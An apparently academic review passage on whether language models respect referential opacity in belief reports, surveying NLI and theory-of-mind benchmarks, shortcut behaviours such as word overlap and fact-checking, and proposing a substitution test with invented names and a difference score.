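Another of the 13 problems swaps co-referring expressions. Smith saw Jones sign a contract, and Jones is the chairman of ITEL. Did Smith see the chairman of ITEL sign it? The answer is "yes", even if Smith had no idea who Jones was. The position of "Jones" is therefore referentially transparent, as is that of "Tully" in Quine's "Crassus heard Tully denounce Catiline", which has the same construction. FraCaS has no matching problem with "believed", where the answer would be "don't know". A model that accepted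 every swap would still get the existing problem right.

MegaVeridicality, which Aaron White and Kyle Rawlins built in 2018, covers far more verbs. Annotators read sentences such as "Someone knew that a particular thing happened" and said whether the thing happened. In *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation*, Poliak, Haldar and colleagues (2018) turned the answers into NLI pairs by matching each sentence with the hypotheses that the thing happened, that it may or may not have happened, and that it didn't happen. The majority answer determines which hypothesis counts as entailed. The 3,938 sentences yield 11,814 pairs, and a model that always answered "not entailed" would be right two-thirds of the time.

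The vague wording stops a model from relying on what it learned about particular people, but leaves no name to replace. The answers also don't show which verbs are opaque. "Knew" is opaque even though it implies that the thing happened, while "failed", one of the transparent verbs in Wu and colleagues' study, implies that the thing didn't happen.

Later datasets use named people. *Exploring RoBERTa's theory of mind through textual entailment* (Cohen, 2021) presents generated NLI pairs about knowing and believing. According to *MindGames* (Sileo and Lernould, 2023), Cohen's task later became the epistemic reasoning task in BIG-bench, a large shared collection of tests for language models. The paper's own dataset, also called MindGames, tests reasoning about what people can work out from public announcements. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, which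 tests whether models distinguish belief, knowledge and fact.

| Dataset | Premise | Question or hypothesis | Answer | Swaps co-referring terms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FraCaS, attitudes | Smith saw Jones sign the contract. Jones is the chairman of ITEL. | Did Smith see the chairman of ITEL sign the contract? | Yes | Once, after "saw" |
| MegaVeridicality | Someone knew that a particular thing happened. | That thing happened. | Entailed | No |
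| Cohen's dataset and the BIG-bench task | Michael thinks he knows that there is milk in the fridge. | Michael knows that there is milk in the fridge. | Not entailed | No |
| MindGames | Two people hear that not everyone's forehead is muddy. | Robert can know whether everyone's forehead is muddy. | True | No |
| KaBLE | I believe that X. | Do I believe that X? | Yes | No |

### RoBERTa and the word-overlap shortcut

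Cohen's Stanford course project shows how a model can get belief inferences right or wrong without accounting for anyone's beliefs. He added openings such as "Michael sees that" or "Ann thinks that" to sentences from SNLI, a widely used NLI dataset from 2015. Six of the verbs were factive, including "knows" and "sees", and the other four were "believes", "thinks", "suspects" and "assumes".

The labels follow from three rules: factive verbs imply that their complements are true, non-factive verbs do not, and both kinds obey closure, meaning that a person also believes whatever their beliefs entail. Cohen merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, "non-entailment", so we cannot tell from his scores whether a model treats a belief that the premise doesn't support as one that the person lacks.

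After fine-tuning on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset of about 433,000 sentence pairs from many kinds of text, RoBERTa-large scored 0.908 on MNLI's own test. On inferences of the form "Ann believes X, so X", its accuracy was 0.006, or about two right answers in 300, because it nearly always predicted that X followed.

Cohen's explanation is that the model uses a word-overlap shortcut, answering "entailment" if the words of the hypothesis already appear in the premise. "Ann believes that X" contains every word of the hypothesis X. Accuracy on the SNLI sentences stayed below chance even with premises in which Ann "wrongly" or "falsely" thinks X. The model had seen plenty of non-factive verbs in training, in about 17,000 MNLI examples divided almost evenly among the three labels.

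Overlap cannot explain every error, because some templates replace X with a different sentence Y that X entails. On these templates, the model seems to have ignored the opening words and based its answer only on whether X entails Y. Given "Ann believes X", it correctly labeled "Bob believes Y" as not entailed only 27% of the time.

Cohen then fine-tuned the model further in two separate attempts. The first used 3,000 examples. Half had the form "Ann believes X, so X" with the label "non-entailment", 23% had the form "Ann knows X, so X" with the label "entailment", and the rest were unchanged SNLI pairs. The table shows the accuracy of each version. In the table, X entails Y, and chance accuracy is 0.5.

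| Inference | Correct label | Before further tuning | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann believes X, so X | Non-entailment | 0.006 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ann believes X, so Ann believes Y | Entailment | 0.936 | 0.003 | 0.0 |
| Ann knows X, so Ann knows Y | Entailment | 0.926 | 0.933 | 0.0 |
| Ann believes X, so Bob believes Y | Non-entailment | 0.27 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| Ann knows X, so Bob knows Y | Non-entailment | 0.283 | 0.013 | 1.0 |

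After the first attempt, the model had learned to judge inferences by the verb. It rejected almost every inference with "believes" and accepted almost every one with "knows", even when the premise said that Ann knew something and the conclusion said that Bob knew it. The model learned this because the verb alone was enough to predict the label in the training examples.

The second training set added examples with an attitude verb in the hypothesis, such as "X, so Ann knows X" and "Ann believes X, so Bob believes X". All the templates of that kind in the set had the label "non-entailment". The model's scores fit the rule "reject the inference if the hypothesis contains an attitude verb" better than Cohen's more complex conclusion that the model now rejected any inference that mentioned two people. The model also rejected every inference from "Ann knows X" to "Ann knows Y", which mentions only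 Ann.

Nobody tested these models on the Lois Lane inference, but each shortcut predicts an answer. In the last column of the table below, the premise is that Jimmy believes both that Superman is Clark Kent and that Superman can fly, and the hypothesis is that he believes Clark Kent can fly. The first row uses the labels recommended earlier for a test.

| Strategy | Lois believes | Lois knows | Jimmy believes |
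|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Reject | Reject | Accept, given closure |
| Word overlap | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Verb-spotting after the first attempt | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Rejecting attitude verbs in the hypothesis | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Only the question about Jimmy would expose the last strategy.

### When closure conflicts with opacity

Cohen's closure rule can give the wrong label for Lois. He writes it as follows, where V<sub>a</sub>(X) means that person a believes, knows or otherwise has an attitude towards X:

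$$((X \to Y) \land V_a(X)) \to V_a(Y)$$

Now add "Superman is Clark Kent" as a premise.

1. Let X be "Superman can fly" and Y be "Clark Kent can fly".
2. Given that Superman is Clark Kent, X entails Y. This is the ordinary substitution, without a belief verb.
3. Lois believes X.
4. By the closure rule, Lois believes Y, so the correct label for the Lois Lane inference is "entailment".

The rule gives this result because it depends on whether X in fact leads to Y, not on whether Lois realises that it does. Cohen's dataset has no identity premises, so no item in it has this label. But if someone added such premises and kept the rule, a model would score higher by ignoring opacity.

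RoBERTa's results show that a model can score high on closure by ignoring the verb rather than by understanding belief reports. Before further tuning, RoBERTa scored 0.936 on "Ann believes X, so Ann believes Y", its best result on any "believes" template in the table, but it also treated almost every belief as true and attributed Ann's beliefs to Bob.

Cohen calls his rules, including closure, "intuitive, or folk, assumptions" rather than laws of logic. He notes that Bob might believe X without realising that X implies Y, which is Lois's situation. He also makes an exception for "forgets", since someone who forgets X need not forget everything that X entails. FraCaS makes a similar exception for "saw". If Smith saw Jones sign the contract while Jones's heart was beating, it does not follow that Smith saw Jones's heart beat.

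A stricter version of closure requires the believer to accept the step from X to Y as well:

$$(V_a(X \to Y) \land V_a(X)) \to V_a(Y)$$

This version supports the inference about Jimmy, but it supports the one about Lois only if she believes that if Superman can fly, so can Clark Kent. On a Fregean view she does not believe this, but under the standard possible-worlds semantics she does if Kripke is right about names. The stricter rule therefore avoids the conflict only for those who already accept that Lois can fail to believe a necessary truth about the two names.

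MindGames applies the stricter rule to knowledge. Sileo and Lernould generated puzzles about people who see or hear facts, and used a program to compute the answers in a logic that assumes perfect reasoning. In one puzzle, Robert and another person hear a public announcement that not everyone's forehead is muddy, so Robert can know whether everyone's forehead is muddy. GPT-4 got this wrong because it instead addressed whether Robert could tell if his own forehead was muddy.

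Each person in MindGames has one name, and the logic treats "Robert's forehead is muddy" as a single unit, so the name inside it can't be swapped for another. A version that tested opacity would need to give some people a second name and announce to only some of the others that both names refer to the same person. For example, Jimmy could hear that Superman is Clark Kent while Lois does not.

The published scores are also old. In 2023, GPT-3 models showed no clear improvement as they grew from about 350 million to 174 billion parameters, while two researchers who tried a sample of the problems averaged 94%. Sileo and Lernould also checked 20 problems by hand, and GPT-3.5 solved 60% of them and GPT-4 70%. Because the questions are true-or-false, random guessing would match or beat GPT-4's score about 6% of the time. A much smaller model reached 83% after training on 11,200 examples, which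 suggests that many of the problems can be solved with shortcuts.

### Fact-checking in KaBLE

KaBLE's 13,000 questions combine 13 question templates with 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false. In the template that has attracted the most attention, the user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The options are "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The correct answer is "yes", even when X is false.

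The 2025 version of the study, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, covers 24 models, including GPT-4o and models from DeepSeek. A Nature Asia press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), compares GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models with earlier ones.

| Result | Older models | GPT-4o and later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in checking true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
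| Accuracy in checking false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop in acknowledging a false belief, compared with a true one, after "I believe that" | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| The same drop after "Mary believes that" | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models were much better at checking facts, but they still often corrected a user's false belief instead of acknowledging that the user held it. They had little trouble acknowledging Mary's false belief. The Lois Lane inference is also about a third person, so the smaller figure, for Mary, is the better guide to how often these models would confuse Lois's beliefs with the facts.

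The KaBLE questions, such as "Do I believe that X?", repeat X word for word, so the results do not show what the models would do with a second name for the same thing. A simple program that answered "yes" whenever the two clauses matched would get every "Do I believe that X?" question right. The same program would reject both the invalid swap for Lois and the valid one for Jimmy.

A fact-checking model could also get a substitution question right by accident. In the story where Lois wrongly believes that Superman is in Paris, it would correctly answer "no" when asked whether she believes that Clark Kent is there, but only because he isn't. To catch this, a test should also ask whether Lois believes that Superman is in Paris. The fact-checking model will answer "no" to this question too, which is wrong.

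In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) examined why models fail on first-person beliefs. They asked ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters "Do I believe that X?" and also tested 17 other expressions in place of "believe". Accuracy was 28 points higher for true statements than for false ones with "believe", and 50 points higher with "vaguely remember".

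With "seriously doubt" the gap reversed, and accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements. A tendency to check facts would explain this too, because a model that checks X will agree that the user doubts it if X is false and resist if X is true. Accuracy on false statements also depended on stated confidence. For the five largest models, it stayed at 73% or higher when users said they were 0% to 80% confident, then fell by 18 to 48 points at "100% confident".

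The models' written reasoning also supports this. In the sample Nguyen and Salim analysed, 43% of responses mainly checked whether X was true. On false statements, these responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37%.

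Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can do the task but confuse it with fact-checking. The effect of the instructions supports this, but because the correct answer is always "yes", any instruction that made a model more willing to say "yes" would also raise its score. Even an instruction that permitted fact-checking raised accuracy on false statements from 48% to 57%. Questions with the answer "no" would help distinguish the two explanations. For example, a substitution item could have Lois say "I believe that Superman can fly, but I'm sure that Clark Kent can't" and then ask "Do I believe that Clark Kent can fly?"

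In another experiment, Nguyen and Salim lowered the models' attention, the mechanism by which one position takes in information from others, so that the models drew less on the words of X while answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy in judging whether the same statements were true fell only from 83% to 80%. A general preference for "yes" would have lowered the second score much more. But the other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects, and the study includes no closed models.

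### Moore's paradox

Someone who says "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" says something absurd, although it could easily be true. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences in 1942. The usual explanation is that the speaker presents herself as believing that it is raining by asserting it, and then denies that she believes it.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 200 sentences of this kind on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. The prompt said that a speaker had sincerely made a statement, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether it made sense. Overall, every model except Haiku with reasoning switched on accepted these sentences less often than coherent ones but more often than contradictions, such as "The side gate is closed, but it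 isn't". People rank the three kinds in the same order.

Paraphrasing the sentences did not raise acceptance, but changing the situation did, which suggests that the models were not reacting to a fixed string of words. In one version, a teacher asks Robin to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin is no longer asserting that the gate is closed, so she can sensibly add that she doesn't believe it. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with only 6 and 15 points for coherent sentences in the same setting.

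Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about the speaker. They used a theory in which a listener works out a speaker's state s from her utterance u:

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\, S_1(u \mid s)$$

P(s) is how likely state s is to begin with, and S<sub>1</sub>(u | s) is how likely a speaker in that state is to say u. If a speaker would never say u in some state, S<sub>1</sub>(u | s) is zero, so a listener who hears u should rule that state out.

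The models did not follow this pattern. When asked what they would say if they had evidence that p is true but did not believe it, they chose only "not p". As listeners, however, they still accepted that a speaker in that state could say "p, but I don't believe that p". Reasoning made such mismatches more common. The written reasoning suggests that the models recalled Moore's paradox and applied a rule about it. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces.

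The Lois Lane inference is a famous example in philosophy, so a model could give the right answer from memory without working out what Lois believes. A test should therefore use new characters and names.

Zheng and colleagues' sentences don't swap names, because the speaker always denies believing the same claim she has just made. But a small change would turn them into a test of opacity. "Superman can fly, but I don't believe that Clark Kent can" makes sense if Lois says it but is absurd if Jimmy does. If a model accepted the sentence from Lois and rejected it from Jimmy, its judgments would depend on what each speaker knows about the names.

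## What chat models answer when asked to substitute

The most direct way to test a chat model is to ask it whether one expression can replace another. Walid Saba of Northeastern University did this in several papers from 2023 and 2024. The models repeatedly approved substitutions he considered invalid, and he concluded that neural networks cannot handle referentially opaque contexts at all. His examples are single prompts to models that are now old, and nobody appears to have published a controlled substitution test on models from 2025 or 2026.

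### Saba's prompts

In one prompt, Saba (2023), in *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language*, noted that the square root of 256 is 16 and asked whether he could substitute "the square root of 256" for "16" in "I saw Mary teaching her little brother that 7 + 9 = 16". The model answered that he could and that the statement would still be accurate. Saba objects that Mary did not teach her brother that 7 + 9 is the square root of 256.

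Another prompt stated that Madrid is the capital of Spain and gave the sentence "John thinks Madrid was not always the capital of Spain". The model approved the swap and produced "John thinks Madrid was not always Madrid". This is a mistake, but it may have nothing to do with "thinks". Without "John thinks", the swap still turns a truth ("Madrid was not always the capital of Spain") into an absurdity, because "not always" refers to times when another city was the capital. The model also said it would replace "Madrid" with "the capital of Spain", but it did the reverse.

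Saba added more examples in *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*. Given that John likes to see films about Billy the Kid, a model inferred that he loves to see films about William H. Bonney, another name for the same outlaw. It also inferred that Mary told her friends something about the capital of Spain, given that she told them something about Madrid. Saba marks both inferences as wrong because John and Mary may not know that the two expressions refer to the same thing.

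Those labels are disputable. If Mary told her friends that Madrid is hot in July, she told them something about the capital of Spain, even if she doesn't know it is the capital. The inference that she told them that the capital of Spain is hot in July fails only on the de dicto reading. Likewise, the films John likes are about William H. Bonney, whatever John calls him. A model that accepted these inferences may have read the reports de re. An example in *Towards Explainable and Language-Agnostic LLMs* (2023) is less doubtful. If Mary states that she wants to visit Paris, it does not follow that she states that she wants to visit the most populous city in France.

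The Mars example combines two errors. Sara believes everything Galileo says, and the model concluded that she knows that Mars rotates on its axis. Saba points out that Sara may not know that Mars is called "the red planet", and that trusting Galileo would give her at most a belief, not knowledge. A model could make the second error even if Mars had only one name in the story.

The label for the square root example is plausible, but for a different reason than Saba gives. He defines an intension as all the properties one can ascribe to an object, including how many operators an arithmetic expression contains. On the usual definition, 16 and the square root of 256 have the same intension because they are equal in every possible world, so standard possible-worlds semantics would allow the swap. The example is hyperintensional, as is the Lois Lane inference if Kripke is right about names.

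The 2023 paper labels the answers only "LLM", but *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024) names GPT-4 and Llama 3 as the best of the several models it tested. All of the models approved the swap that produces "Madrid was not always Madrid". The models also concluded that Devon knows that Olga is a student, although this required Devon to know that she was a client. This second error is a failure to apply the stricter version of closure and doesn't involve swapping names, since Olga has only one name in the example.

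None of these examples has a matched control, either without the belief verb or with a believer who knows the identity. A model that approves every substitution would give the same answers, and so would one that took "can I replace" as a question about whether the arithmetic stays correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that passing or failing one test does not establish whether a capacity is present. A child may fail a false-belief test because she misunderstands the question, and a model's performance can depend on the format of the prompt.

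### The argument that networks are purely extensional

Saba believes that larger models will make the same mistakes, because the cause lies in how neural networks work. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. "16" and "the square root of 256" have the same value and differ only in other respects, such as how they are built.
2. A neural network processes numbers, multiplying its inputs by weights and adding the results. Infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights give the same output, say 0.87, so nobody can work back from the output to the parts that produced it.
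3. A symbolic program can keep a tree that records the parts of an expression and how they combine. A network keeps no such record.
4. A network therefore handles expressions only by their values, and cannot respect a difference between two expressions with the same value.

The last step does not follow, because the numbers inside a language model are not the values of the expressions it reads. The model receives tokens, and it starts with different vectors for "16" and "SQRT(256)", just as it does for "Superman" and "Clark Kent". It has to learn from its training or the input text that the two names refer to one man. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model's vectors resemble Frege's senses more than his references.

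Saba is right that a single weighted sum does not reveal its parts, but a transformer does not reduce a text to one sum. When it processes a later word, it can still use the vectors at earlier positions, including those for the original names. Working with numbers can't in itself be the obstacle either, since every digital computer stores symbols as numbers, including the trees in the symbolic systems Saba recommends.

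Some experimental results also count against the claim that language models are purely extensional. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026), models interpreted expressions that identify people by their relations to one another. They averaged 66% on the extensional version of the task, which required finding the person in a described universe, and 99.4% on the other three versions, which were closer to translation. Purely extensional systems should not do worst on the extensional version. In that study, however, "intensional" refers to translating expressions, so the high scores are not evidence about belief reports.

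Wu and colleagues' artificial-language experiment is more directly relevant. Their GPT-2-like model usually gave the right answer even in the variant where substitution can fail. This contradicts the claim that networks always fail when expressions have the same extension but can't be interchanged, although that variant contains no belief reports.

### The nearest tests on newer models

Some recent benchmarks include items about how a character identifies an object but do not ask for a substitution. *CogToM* (2026) has a category called "identity false beliefs", for things that look, sound or smell like something else. If someone mistakes a sponge for a rock, a model can report that false belief without deciding whether "sponge" may replace "rock" in another report about the same person.

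*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scene with three apples on a tree, the largest of which is hidden from Grandpa by leaves. When a child asks for the big apple, he picks the medium one, which is the biggest he can see. To predict this, a model has to work out what "the big apple" refers to for Grandpa. This is a useful related test, but it involves one expression that refers to different objects for two people, whereas the Lois Lane case involves two names for the same person. Success on it would therefore not show whether a model accepts swapping "Superman" and "Clark Kent" in a report of what Lois believes.

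The newer models do well on the more ordinary belief stories in that benchmark. Given only text, Claude Opus 4.7 got every question right in 98.1% of these stories and GPT-5.4 in 96.2%, compared with 84.4% for people. On stories that combined second-order beliefs with desires, the figures were 57.1% for Claude, 47.6% for GPT and 25% for people. These scores give no reason to expect current models to repeat the mistakes Saba recorded, but they do not rule this out.

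### What false-belief stories show

Researchers have tested false beliefs far more often than substitution. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers and finds that most of the work uses two classic tests: the Sally-Anne test, in which an object is moved, and the Smarties test, in which a familiar container holds something unexpected.

Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, contrast this with evidence that small changes to the stories make models fail. Ullman had altered two of Kosinski's stories so that the character's belief was true, and an older GPT-3 model got all eight of his versions wrong.

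Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, cope better with such changes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) presents 14 new questions based on Ullman's alterations. On ten of them, Claude scored 100% with reasoning on and 70% with it off. On the other four, Claude scored zero either way, and GPT-5 was the only model tested that earned any credit.

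In one of those four, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves it onto a suitcase in the same room. Adu can see the flower when he comes back, so he has no reason to look on the chest. Claude's reasoning summary called the story "a classic false belief task" and gave the standard answer, the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the model failed because the answer requires picturing the scene. It may also have matched the story to a familiar pattern and given the usual answer, and they accept that their study cannot rule out such shortcuts in every test.

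Reporting only false-belief scores can hide a habit of this kind. The table gives percentages of correct answers on a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories. Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues collected the data, and de Haan and colleagues reproduce them.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| QwQ 32B preview | 27.5 | 90.0 | 58.8 |
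| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

GPT-4o and QwQ usually failed when the character was mistaken. The two OpenAI reasoning models almost never did, but they usually failed when the character was right. A substitution test that asked only about Lois and never about Jimmy could likewise make a model look more capable than it is.

The verb also affects the answer. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models on 192 short passages. Each passage ended with an unfinished sentence, and they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the object's old and new locations:

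$$\text{log odds} = \log P(\text{old location}) - \log P(\text{new location})$$

The correct log odds are positive if the character did not see the move and negative if she did. In 14 of the models, the log odds depended reliably on what the character had seen. The best models reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for 613 people. The study left out the leading closed models, which might have done better.

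Both people and models chose the old location more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The word "thinks" seems to suggest that John is mistaken. The effect in people was near the middle of the models' range, so statistical patterns in text could in principle explain it. When asked to substitute, a model might reject a conclusion with "thinks" partly because the word suggests that the belief is false. Nguyen and Salim also found large differences between verbs when they asked models to confirm a user's belief.

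How a question asks about a belief can matter even more. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B identified what a character knew in 99.4% of cases, but predicted what the character would do in only 28.9%. Each question had two options, so guessing would have scored 50%, but the model usually chose the wrong action. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its score to 63.2%. A substitution test that only asks what Pim or Lois believes could therefore overestimate how well a model uses that information, as Apperly's experiments with children also suggest.

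### Two ways to pass a moved-object story

Two systems can both get perfect scores on moved-object stories and still make opposite mistakes about names. For example, two simple programs could each keep a separate list of beliefs for each character, and add a new fact to a character's list only if that character is present when it happens. Both would pass the Sally-Anne test, because Sally's list would still give the old location after Anne moves the object.

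One program stores facts by person or object, so when the narrator says that Superman is Clark Kent, it merges its entries for the two names. It will then report that Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly. The other program stores facts by name and never merges entries. It answers that Lois does not believe this, but it gives the same answer for Jimmy, who knows that both names belong to one man.

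To answer both questions correctly, a program would have to treat "Superman is Clark Kent" as another fact that some characters know and others do not. A moved-object story cannot test this, because each object in it has only one name.

### A test with invented names

A substitution test can separate these possibilities by varying whether the believer knows the identity and whether the sentence uses an attitude verb. For example, a story could open with the fact that Velka Tosh, a singer at the theatre, is also the baker Dessa Murn. In one version, Pim has met both and thinks they are two women; in the other, he knows they are the same woman. The story ends with either "Pim believes that Velka Tosh sold the boat" or "Pim helped Velka Tosh sell the boat". The model must classify the same sentence with "Dessa Murn" in place of "Velka Tosh" as following from the story, ruled out by it, or neither.

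| | Pim does not know the identity | Pim knows the identity |
|---|---|---|
| "believes that Velka Tosh sold the boat" | Neither | Follows, given closure |
| "helped Velka Tosh sell the boat" | Follows | Follows |

"Helped" is a good control because the test sentence can keep the same names and almost all the same words. If Velka Tosh and Dessa Murn are the same woman and Pim helped Velka Tosh sell the boat, then he helped Dessa Murn sell it, whoever he thought she was. The instructions should say that a belief counts as Pim's only if he would put it that way himself, so that the model does not read the report de re. Repeating the test without this instruction would show which reading the model adopts by default.

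Every story also needs a question about the original sentence. In half of the belief stories, the narrator should add that nobody sold the boat, so that a model that answers from the facts gets this question wrong. The order of the names and the position of the identity statement should vary.

Invented names stop a model from answering from memory of Lois Lane, but a fixed set of published stories would soon recreate the problem. Hu and colleagues warn that developers can keep updating closed models on new test items, which improves a model's results on those items without changing how it solves them. They call this "training away". A program could avoid it by generating new names and stories for each run.

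Invented names are open to Wieckowski's objection to fictional names. A smaller set of stories about little-known real people with two names would show whether using invented names affects the models' answers.

### Scoring the answers

Let A be the percentage of stories in a condition where the model says that the substituted sentence follows. The score D measures how much Pim's knowledge changes this percentage after "believes", minus how much it changes it after "helped":

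$$D = (A_{\text{believes, informed}} - A_{\text{believes, ignorant}}) - (A_{\text{helped, informed}} - A_{\text{helped, ignorant}})$$

A perfect model scores (100 − 0) − (100 − 100) = 100. The figures in the table below are invented for illustration. The four middle columns give the percentage of swaps that each imaginary model accepts. For accuracy, any refusal counts as correct when Pim is ignorant and the verb is "believes".

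| Imaginary model | Believes, ignorant | Believes, informed | Helped, ignorant | Helped, informed | Accuracy | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Accepts every swap | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| Refuses every swap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Refuses after "believes" | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| Refuses if Pim is ignorant | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 0 |
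| Imperfect but sensitive | 30 | 80 | 90 | 94 | 83.5 | 46 |

Three of the shortcuts reach 75% accuracy, not far below the 83.5% of the model whose answers depend on what Pim knows. But D is zero for every shortcut. D is also less affected by a general tendency to reject conclusions with "believes", because that tendency lowers acceptance whether Pim is ignorant or informed.

Running the same four conditions with Superman and Clark Kent would expose a model that relies on memory. Suppose that it accepts the swap after "believes" 4% of the time when Lois doesn't know the secret, and only 12% of the time when someone has told her, because it still gives the textbook answer. If it accepts 98% of the swaps after "helped" in both cases, D is only 8. With invented names, the same model might accept 85% of swaps after "believes" for an ignorant believer and 90% for an informed one, for a D of 5.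 Its accuracy for ignorant believers, the case philosophers usually ask about, would then fall from 96% to 15%.

D also needs enough stories to be reliable. If each condition has n independent stories and p is the proportion of swaps accepted in a condition, the standard error of D in percentage points is

$$100\sqrt{\frac{\sum p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where the sum covers the four conditions. For the imperfect model in the table, 200 stories per condition give a standard error of about 5 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 36 to 56. With ten stories per condition, the interval runs from about 1 to 91. Asking the same question ten times would not solve this, because repeated answers to one story are not independent.

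A model can also score zero because its answers follow the view of Salmon and Soames, who hold that accepting every swap is correct. A question about Pim's behaviour avoids this dispute. Suppose he wants to congratulate the woman he thinks sold the boat when the theatre is closed but the bakery is open. If he knows that the singer is the baker, he can go to the bakery. If he thinks they are two women, he has no reason to look for the singer there, and philosophers on both sides can agree on that.

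## Whether internal representations keep the believer's way of identifying someone

Correct answers to every question about Pim would not show whether a model stores how he identifies the woman who sold the boat. Researchers have located internal states that track which character believes what, and they have changed models' answers by altering those states. But nobody seems to have run such an experiment with a person or object that has two names, only one of which the believer would use, so the existing results don't test opacity.

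### Three things that could happen to the name

A language model that reads "Lois believes that Superman flies" could replace the name with a representation of the man that it also uses for "Clark Kent". By the middle layers, the sentence would then produce the same vectors with either name, and the model would infer that Lois believes that Clark Kent flies.

Or the model could keep the name without linking it to Lois. Its states would record that the text used "Superman", but not that Lois thinks of the man as Superman. Such a model might not substitute "Clark Kent" for "Superman" when reporting Lois's beliefs, but it would also not make the substitution for Jimmy, who knows that both names belong to one man.

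The model could also keep the name and link it to Lois. Its states would then differ between Lois and Jimmy. The model represents the believer's way of identifying someone only in this case.

Recovering the name from its own token would not show whether the model has linked it to Lois. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the vector that is already there:

$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}$$

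Here r<sup>(ℓ)</sup> is the vector at one position in layer ℓ, Attn is what attention brings in from other positions, and MLP is the result of further processing at the same position. The first vector, r<sup>(0)</sup>, comes from the word itself, so a probe can probably still recover "Superman" many layers later. The probe could also do this for the sentence "Superman flies", which isn't about anyone's beliefs.

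Finding information about Lois at that token would not settle the matter either, because attention can copy her name from earlier in the sentence without copying anything about what she knows. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) also shows that the information at a name can be about something other than what it names. In simple texts about beakers, a probe recovered a beaker's state best from the words that mentioned it. In a text-based game, however, reading an object's state from mentions of a different object was only 1–3% worse than from mentions of the object itself.

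Behaviour can sometimes rule out a fully shared representation of two names for the same person. Suppose a model answers that Lois believes Clark Kent flies when a story contains "Lois believes that Clark Kent flies", but not when "Superman" replaces "Clark Kent" in that sentence. Only the name differs between the texts, so some internal state must have preserved the difference. A model that accepts every swap of one name for the other may still have kept the names without using them, so its answers don't establish that the representation is shared.

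### Whether models resolve a name or description to its bearer

The first possibility requires the model to work out whom an expression refers to. Models often do this in their early or middle layers, at least in factual text. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes how to observe this by copying a vector from one text into a prompt that leads the model to describe whatever the vector represents. The prompt contains a few examples, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", followed by a slot for the copied vector.

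With "Diana, Princess of Wales" as the source text, the model Vicuna 13B described Wales when the vector came from the first three layers, the title when it came from layer 4 or 5, and Diana herself when it came from layer 6. This is one example, but *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found something similar in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It held an entity's vector fixed at a given layer and tested whether the model could still produce a fact about the entity. In both models, the vector was enough for the model to produce the fact by the early-to-middle layers.

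*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) comes closest to testing for a shared representation. It measured whether different mentions of the same entity have similar vectors and whether mentions of different entities have dissimilar ones. Five models scored between 0.66 and 0.9 on measures analogous to precision and recall. Information about the entity was concentrated in a small part of the vector space in early layers. The rest of the vector could still contain the name "Superman" alongside a shared representation of the man. The study compared different expressions for one entity, but it did not examine how a believer identifies that entity.

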